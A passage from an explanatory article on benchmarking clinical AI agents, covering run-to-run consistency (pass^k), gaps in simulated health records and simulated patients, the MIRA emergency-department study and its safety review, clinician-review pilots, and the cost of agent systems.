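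The study found no task that an agent passed on every run even though the clinical content of its order changed. The results show that weak agents fail inconsistently, not that the grader approves conflicting treatments. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a stronger model might show none of this inconsistency. Both models were compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, and many of their errors came from writing their own web requests. The exact rates shouldn't be applied to current frontier agents.

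A temperature of zero, which MedAgentBench uses, doesn't guarantee identical runs either. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent clinical questions to the models at this setting, 20 times for each combination of model, question and random seed. The answers were always identical when the server handled one request at a time, but 4 of the 12 combinations produced more than one answer when it handled other requests alongside them, as a hospital's server normally would. The differences were in the text, not in any clinical order.

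### From one pass to every pass

The usual way to include repeatability in a score is pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of *k* attempts. If the agent passes task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and the attempts are independent, then for *N* tasks

pass^k = (*p*₁ᵏ + *p*₂ᵏ + … + *p*_Nᵏ) / *N*.

An ordinary score is the average of the *p*ᵢ, and the same average can lead to very different values of pass^k. Suppose an agent scores 91%. If it always passes 91% of the tasks and always fails the rest, pass^k stays at 91% however often it repeats them. If it instead has a 91% chance on every task, pass^k is 0.91ᵏ. This second case is the lowest value possible for a given average. Applied to the three scores that Chen and colleagues report, it gives:

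| Single-attempt score | Lowest pass^3 | Lowest pass^5 | Lowest pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.0% | 94.1% | 90.4% | 81.7% |
| 91.0% | 75.4% | 62.4% | 38.9% |
| 88.67% | 69.7% | 54.8% | 30.0% |

An agent that scores 91% on a single run could therefore pass anywhere from 39% to 91% of the tasks ten times in a row. Chen and colleagues write that an agent needs over 95% accuracy for patients to be safe. Their agent with memory meets that standard on single attempts, with a score of 98%, but it could still pass fewer than 95% of the tasks three times in a row.

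Real agents fall between the two extremes. On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 passed 46.3% of tasks on single attempts and 28.0% in all three attempts. If it had the same chance of passing every task, the second figure would have been 9.9%. The Qwen3-8B model that Mantravadi and colleagues trained on worked examples averaged 34.1% and passed 25.5% of tasks in all four attempts, compared with the 1.4% expected if every task had the same chance. Both agents could do some tasks reliably and others hardly at all, but a sizeable share of their passes still depended on the run.

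Repeating the tasks also doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 300 of them. If the tasks were independent, a score of 91% would have a 95% margin of error of about ±3 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because tasks in the same family tend to pass or fail together. *Medmarks* recommends averaging several runs because there are only 300 cases. Averaging reduces the effect of variation between the agent's runs, but only adding more kinds of task would reduce the uncertainty from the small number of families.

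A high pass^k does not show that the agent did the clinical work either. A null agent behaves identically every time, so its score of 41.7% on the uncorrected tasks would stay the same over any number of attempts. Pass^k also treats five different failures of one task the same as five identical ones.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend reporting how often the orders themselves differ between runs. Their measure is the share of all pairs of runs of a task in which the orders differ. If an agent places the same referral in four runs and omits it in the fifth, 4 of the 10 pairs differ, for a score of 0.4. At the higher temperature, the average was 0.29 for Qwen and 0.78 for Llama. Unlike a count of tasks with at least one difference, this measure doesn't automatically rise as a benchmark adds runs. Developers whose benchmarks already repeat tasks can calculate it from saved transcripts.

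## What can a simulated record not show?

Every check described so far compares an agent's work with a chart, and a chart can be wrong about the patient. Suppose two patients have identical charts with empty allergy lists, but one patient has had a severe reaction to penicillin that nobody recorded. An agent that reads the list and orders amoxicillin makes the same calls, sends the same payload and leaves the same record for both. Both runs therefore get the same result from a request check, a state check and a log check, although one of the orders is dangerous. Repeating the task doesn't expose the error, because every attempt starts from the same incomplete chart.

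### Data missing from the chart

Real charts have gaps, and benchmark builders add more when they choose which data to include. Jiang and colleagues left clinical notes and as-needed drug orders out of MedAgentBench and kept only six kinds of vital sign.

The missing drug orders could affect the naloxone task, where the right answer depends on the patient's opioid orders. Doctors often prescribe opioids to be taken as needed. If a patient's only opioid order were of this kind, the record would show no opioids, and the grader would wrongly count ordering no naloxone as correct. The grader can't detect the error because it queries the same record as the agent.

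If a simulated record has no notes, an agent can't learn from it that a patient has already declined a referral, or that the laboratory suspected a potassium sample was spoiled. PhysicianBench includes notes, such as the telephone note that settled the diagnosis in the adrenal insufficiency task.

### MIRA's emergency department

A clinician can fill some of these gaps by talking to the patient. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) built a simulation that lets an agent do the same, described in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*. Their agent, MIRA, handles a whole emergency visit. It questions a simulated patient by chat, orders tests, drugs and procedures through a FHIR server, then admits the patient with a diagnosis. *Nature* published the study in June 2026, but MIRA runs on GPT-4o, a much older model, so its scores probably understate what current agents can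 do.

The 574 cases come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of real patients at a Boston hospital. Each patient had one of eight conditions, including appendicitis, pneumonia and pancreatic cancer. Ferber and colleagues used a different standard for each kind of decision:

| MIRA's decision | Standard |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The diagnosis recorded at discharge |
| Tests and procedures | Those that the original doctors ordered |
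| List of the patient's usual drugs | The hospital's own list |
| New drugs | Current treatment guidelines |

The evaluation did not compare new drugs with the original prescriptions because the cases date from 2008 to 2019 and practice has changed since. A language model decided whether each diagnosis matched the discharge record. A physician rechecked 200 of these decisions and agreed with 96.5% of them.

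MIRA's diagnosis matched in 88.9% of cases, ranging from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia. Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same simulated patient and tests available. MIRA was right on 87.8% of these, a group of four board-certified physicians on 78.1%, and a group of six physicians with mixed experience on 71.1%.

#### Patients the benchmark left out

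These results apply only to patients whose charts contain enough data for a diagnosis. Two physicians reviewed 600 candidate cases and removed 26 that didn't. Some pneumonia cases lacked the data probably because another hospital had taken the chest X-ray, and its report reached the bedside on paper but never entered the Boston system. Removing these cases was fair because MIRA couldn't have read the report. But hospitals still see such patients, and the benchmark can't show whether an agent would notice that a crucial document was missing.

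An earlier filter removed patients whose emergency diagnosis differed from the one at discharge, so the original emergency doctors were roughly right in every remaining case. Board-certified physicians in the simulation scored 78.1%. The comparison is not a fair test of skill because the filter kept only the original doctors' successes, but some of the difference could come from what those doctors saw and heard and never wrote down. According to the paper's supplement, some of their decisions may have relied on such details.

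#### A patient written in hindsight

The simulated patient answers from a history that a doctor wrote for the discharge summary, after the diagnosis was known. If MIRA asks about something outside that history, the patient replies that they don't know. MIRA therefore can't discover an undocumented penicillin allergy by asking, though a real patient might well mention one.

A doctor who knows the diagnosis may also select and arrange the symptoms to fit it. In the published peer review, one referee called the simulated patient a "perfect historian" and suspected that this inflated MIRA's results. In response, Ferber and colleagues had a physician read all 933 conversations that MIRA and the two physician groups held on the 311 cases. The physician found none in which the patient revealed the diagnosis too early.

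Checking for a revealed diagnosis may not be enough. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, gave four small open models different descriptions of the same 1,053 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV and asked them to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

| What the model read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
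| Summary in the style of existing benchmarks | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses lowered all the scores but left the gaps almost unchanged. Many of the remaining clues were symptom words, such as "melena" (black stools caused by bleeding in the gut). The patient may have reported the symptom on arrival, but MIMIC-IV has no notes from that moment to confirm this. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

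They didn't test MIRA, but its simulated patient relies on the same kind of history. Any inflation should affect MIRA's 88.9% more than its lead over the physicians, because they questioned the same patient. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that six interactive agents scored higher with the retrospective texts, but their ranking barely changed. The texts could still favor MIRA over the physicians, since a language model might pick up written clues that a physician overlooks.

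### Tests that nobody ordered

A retrospective record contains results only for tests that the original doctors ordered. In an example from the supplement, MIRA requests a long list of blood values for a patient with pneumonia. Most come back, but the D-dimer, a test that helps to rule out blood clots, returns "N/A" because it hadn't been ordered. MIRA's request may have been sensible, but the record can't show what the result would have been or whether it would have changed the treatment.

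The "N/A" may itself be a clue. Ferber and colleagues kept appendicitis cases only if the patient had abdominal imaging, so an agent that requested an abdominal scan and got "N/A" could rule out appendicitis without any medical reason. MIRA had no information about how the team selected the cases, so it is unlikely to have used this shortcut, but any "N/A" suggests that the original doctors saw no need for the test.

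A language model could instead invent the missing result. In their reply to the referees, Ferber and colleagues reject this because the model would have to account for how the patient's diseases and drugs interact, and someone would have to check the invented results. They compare "N/A" to a broken laboratory machine or a spoiled sample. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a hospital doctor can usually send another sample.

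Zhu and colleagues found that simulated laboratory results pointed to the true diagnosis less well than real ones, which supports the caution about invented results. General models prompted to act as the laboratory preserved only 16% to 62% of the diagnostic signal in real results, while models trained on hospital data preserved 70% to 84%. Telling the simulators the diagnosis made almost no difference, so the main problem was that the invented results were less informative, not that they gave away the answer.

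The same gap affects how Ferber and colleagues score test orders. They use a measure called the Tversky distance, where 0 is a perfect match with the original doctors. Let *c* be the number of tests that both MIRA and the doctors ordered, *x* the number that only MIRA ordered, and *m* the number that only the doctors ordered. The distance is

*D* = 1 − *c* / (*c* + 2*x* + *m*).

If the doctors ordered four tests and an agent orders three of them, its distance is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. If it also orders a D-dimer that the doctors didn't, the distance rises to 1 − 3/6 = 0.50, whether the extra test was wasteful or would have found a clot. For blood tests, MIRA's distance was 0.607 and the board-certified physicians' was 0.784, so MIRA's orders were closer to what the Boston doctors did. According to the supplement, those doctors' choices were only one of many valid routes to a diagnosis and sometimes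 depended on local habits or on which equipment was free.

### A patient who doesn't respond to treatment

The MedAgentBench potassium task ends once the agent orders the drug and the follow-up test. Even if the server stored both orders, no new potassium level would appear the next morning, because the rule *T* that updates the record has no effect on the patient's body.

In a hospital, a patient's potassium might still be low the morning after a replacement dose, perhaps because the patient also lacks magnesium and can't hold on to potassium. If the patient's kidneys are failing, the level might be dangerously high. Good care includes reading that result and changing the treatment, but an agent that places a correct order gets full marks even if it would never look at the follow-up.

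Training environments have the same limitation. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), the agent interviews a simulated patient and submits a diagnosis and treatment plan, but the simulator doesn't model the treatment's effects. An automatic grader compares the plan with the scenario data, and its assessment is used in place of the outcome. The agent therefore learns to match the scenario, which is useful only to the extent that the scenario reflects good care.

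*A clinical environment simulator for dynamic AI evaluation* proposes a "patient engine" that would simulate how the disease progresses and responds to the agent's decisions, and a "hospital engine" that would track beds, staff and equipment. This design could expose errors that take time to cause harm. But the patient engine would have to predict the effects of treatment correctly, which is harder than inventing one plausible blood result. If a prediction was wrong, an agent could be marked down for a good decision.

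#### MIRA's safety review

The safety findings for MIRA depend on the same incomplete information. A board-certified physician reviewed MIRA's decisions for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys, no conflicts between drugs and allergies, no dangerous opioid prescriptions and no unsafe use of drugs that can disturb the heart rhythm.

Finding no cases among 56 patients is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The physician also rated a decision "safe" if the record contained evidence to support it, and "likely safe" if nothing in the record contradicted it. Prescribing amoxicillin to a patient with an unrecorded penicillin allergy could therefore count as "likely safe".

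The same review covered 468 prescriptions, of which 11 had the wrong numerical dose and 15 the wrong route. It also flagged three cases of duplicated treatment. In one, MIRA correctly started two blood thinners together, warfarin and enoxaparin, for a patient with a clot in the lungs, but didn't write that the enoxaparin should stop after five to seven days. Ferber and colleagues suggest that the ward team would normally correct this. If nobody did, the patient could bleed. The simulation ends at admission, so it can't show whether the team corrects the order or the patient bleeds.

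The hospital records also could not test whether MIRA knew when to admit a patient, because all 574 patients had been admitted and a program that admitted everyone would have made no mistakes. Ferber and colleagues wrote 80 new cases of pneumonia and lung clots, with answers based on standard risk scores. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission by those scores and 9 of the 42 who could have gone home. The new cases are a useful test of whether MIRA's decisions agree with the risk scores, but they cannot show how the patients would have fared at home, because the patients were invented.

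### Working through the screen

FHIR lets an agent request specific data. Clinicians usually work through screens, where they may notice something they weren't looking for. A doctor who opens the results page to check a potassium level might see that the patient's haemoglobin has fallen by a third since last week, although nobody flagged it. An agent that searches for the potassium code receives only potassium results, so it would miss the fall in haemoglobin, and a grader that checks only the potassium task would still pass it.

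*MedUIGym* (2026) tests agents on the screens of a simulated hospital EHR, which they operate with a mouse and keyboard. Its 15,739 tasks come from 17 existing benchmarks. The argument for this approach is that an agent meant to do clinicians' work should be able to use their software. The interface can change the result. Bedi and colleagues found in HealthAdminBench that the same model passed far fewer tasks from screenshots than from structured text.

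A hospital could connect its agent directly through FHIR, in which case the agent wouldn't need to use a mouse. *MedUIGym* provides access to the same records through a graphical interface, FHIR requests or database queries, so researchers could run the same task with and without the graphical interface to distinguish trouble using the interface from poor clinical decisions.

The interface also complicates the comparison between MIRA and physicians. MIRA sent its test orders as lists of names, while the physicians ticked boxes on a screen. The team deliberately left out panels, which let a doctor order many blood values with one click, so everyone had to choose each value separately from 246 options. MIRA ordered 51.1% of the blood values that the original doctors had obtained, and the board-certified physicians ordered 28.3%. The physicians may have ordered fewer partly because ticking dozens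 of boxes is tedious.

#### Drafts and paper documents

In MIRA's sandbox, an order takes effect without anyone else's approval. The paper's supplement suggests that a hospital could instead hold the agent's orders as drafts until a physician reviews and approves them. Suppose an agent drafts an antibiotic order and the doctor goes home without opening it. A state check that looks only for the right patient, drug and dose would find the draft and pass the run, but the patient would get no antibiotic. Checking the order's status would catch this. But no check of a simulated record can predict how often real doctors would leave drafts unsigned.

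The contents of scanned documents may not exist as data at all. MIRA handles only text and tables, and the supplement lists scans, photographs, handwritten notes and images from other hospitals as sources it can't yet use. A referral letter may record that the patient stopped taking warfarin last month while the drug list still includes it. If the benchmark leaves out the letter, its grader will treat the outdated list as correct.

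### The people around the agent

Because care passes between people, a record taken at one moment can make a normal handover look like an omission. In Ferber and colleagues' study, MIRA documented 95.2% of the drugs that patients took before coming to hospital, while board-certified physicians documented 12.5%, even with full credit for writing "continue home medications".

An earlier version of this comparison gave the physicians no such credit, and one referee objected that it measured whether they followed the study's instructions rather than their clinical skill. Ferber and colleagues agree that the result doesn't show clinical superiority. Emergency doctors often treat the urgent problem first and leave the full drug list to the ward team, nurses or pharmacists. A state check at the end of the emergency visit can't distinguish a task the doctor forgot from one a colleague will finish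 an hour later.

The record can also look complete when the handover has failed. PhysicianBench has a tool for sending messages, so a grader can confirm that the agent wrote to the surgeon on call. But the simulation has no surgeon, so the grader can't confirm that a surgeon would have read the message before the patient got worse.

#### Review by a clinician

When a clinician reviews an agent's work, the patient's safety depends on both of them. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at a Stanford hospital unit, where an AI agent drafted discharge summaries for 11 physicians. The physicians used the drafts in 57% of discharges. In a sample of 100, they rated 88% as having no potential for harm, but reported omissions in 25% and inaccuracies in 20%.

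According to the pilot study, physicians could identify the omissions during review, and none of the omissions changed immediate decisions about care. A sandbox would have graded only the drafts, so it would have counted the omissions but not the physicians' corrections. It also couldn't have shown that using the tool gave physicians a misleading impression of how much time it saved. More than 65% thought it saved them time, but the average saving was 2.9 minutes per summary, which wasn't statistically significant.

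Live studies can measure this combined effect on a large scale. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI tool that warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI attributes these reductions partly to the clinics' efforts to persuade staff to use the tool. The study provides little evidence about agents that place orders by themselves, but it measures whether clinicians change their decisions when the software warns them, which no sandbox can do.

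#### Asking physicians to rate the answers

OpenAI also had physicians directly rate ChatGPT responses that drew on connected health records, in *ChatGPT connects health records and healthcare sources*. The responses covered 27 uses, such as medication reviews and handover summaries. Over 4,363 ratings, the physicians judged 99.1% of the responses safe. In a separate test with questions about large US healthcare datasets, they rated the accuracy of more than 93% of answers as good or better for each of five data sources.

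Physicians can recognize a dangerous recommendation that no programmer thought to write a rule for, and they can accept a reasonable answer that differs from the expected one, so their ratings cover some of what record checks miss. But physicians are rating a response, which doesn't establish that the agent could place the right order or that the order would be in the record afterwards. A handover summary can also seem safe to a physician who doesn't know that it leaves out a drug.

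One use could also be much less safe than the average. About 39 of the 4,363 ratings were not "safe". If the ratings were spread evenly over the 27 uses, each use would have about 160, and if all 39 were in medication review, its failure rate would be nearly a quarter. OpenAI also ran this test on its own product, and the figures include no comparison with answers written by physicians.

### Grading the process and its cost

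*How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Kather and colleagues, 2026), a Perspective published in *PLOS Medicine* in July, argues that benchmarks should assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources, as well as final outputs. Two of its four authors, Ferber and Kather, also worked on MIRA.

Evidence for the point about resources comes from *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026), which the Perspective cites and which Ferber and Kather also co-wrote. The study compared the model Llama-4 on its own with OpenManus, an agent system built on it. It roughly measured the computing each used by counting tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

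| Test | Llama-4 alone | Agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations: correct | 51.4% | 60.3% |
| Simulated consultations: tokens per case | 14,576 | 168,957 |
| Hard exam questions: correct | 23.2% | 30.3% |
| Hard exam questions: tokens per question | 276 | 29,150 |

The agent system used about 12 times as many tokens in the consultations and over 100 times as many on the exam questions. Its gain was statistically significant on the exam questions but not in the consultations. A benchmark that reported only the share of correct answers would not show the extra token use.

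An agent's use of clinical resources matters more to patients than its use of tokens. One of MIRA's referees argued that an agent that gains accuracy by ordering more tests is "just expensive", and that extra tests can lead to unnecessary follow-up. Ferber and colleagues replied that MIRA's extra tests were mostly cheap blood tests, and that it ordered no more imaging than the physicians did. They also found that it never ordered two CT scans of the same region for one patient.

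A record check can count scans and blood tests, so state-based grading can already cover part of what the Perspective asks for. Log checks cover part of process safety, but clinical reasoning is harder to grade with code because an agent can place the right order for the wrong reason. It is also easier to count orders than to judge their value. An unnecessary CT scan appears in the record as one more order, but a simulated patient is never harmed by the radiation or helped by an unexpected finding.

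The case for keeping record checks is mainly practical. Once written, a check can grade thousands of runs at almost no cost, and it always gives the same result for the same run. Human review is much slower, and even the *Nature* study had a physician check safety for only 56 patients. When a referee suggested that a clinician stand in for the health record and supply realistic results for unexpected tests, Ferber and colleagues declined because they wanted a benchmark that others could scale up and reproduce.

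Record checks are also easier to audit. Mantravadi and colleagues could trace the misjudged CT scan orders to the grader's code, correct it and grade the runs again. If a physician had misjudged the orders, a second physician might have disagreed, but nobody could have rerun the first physician's reasoning to find the error. But auditing the code would not help the patient with the unrecorded penicillin allergy, because the grader's rule is correct and the chart is wrong.
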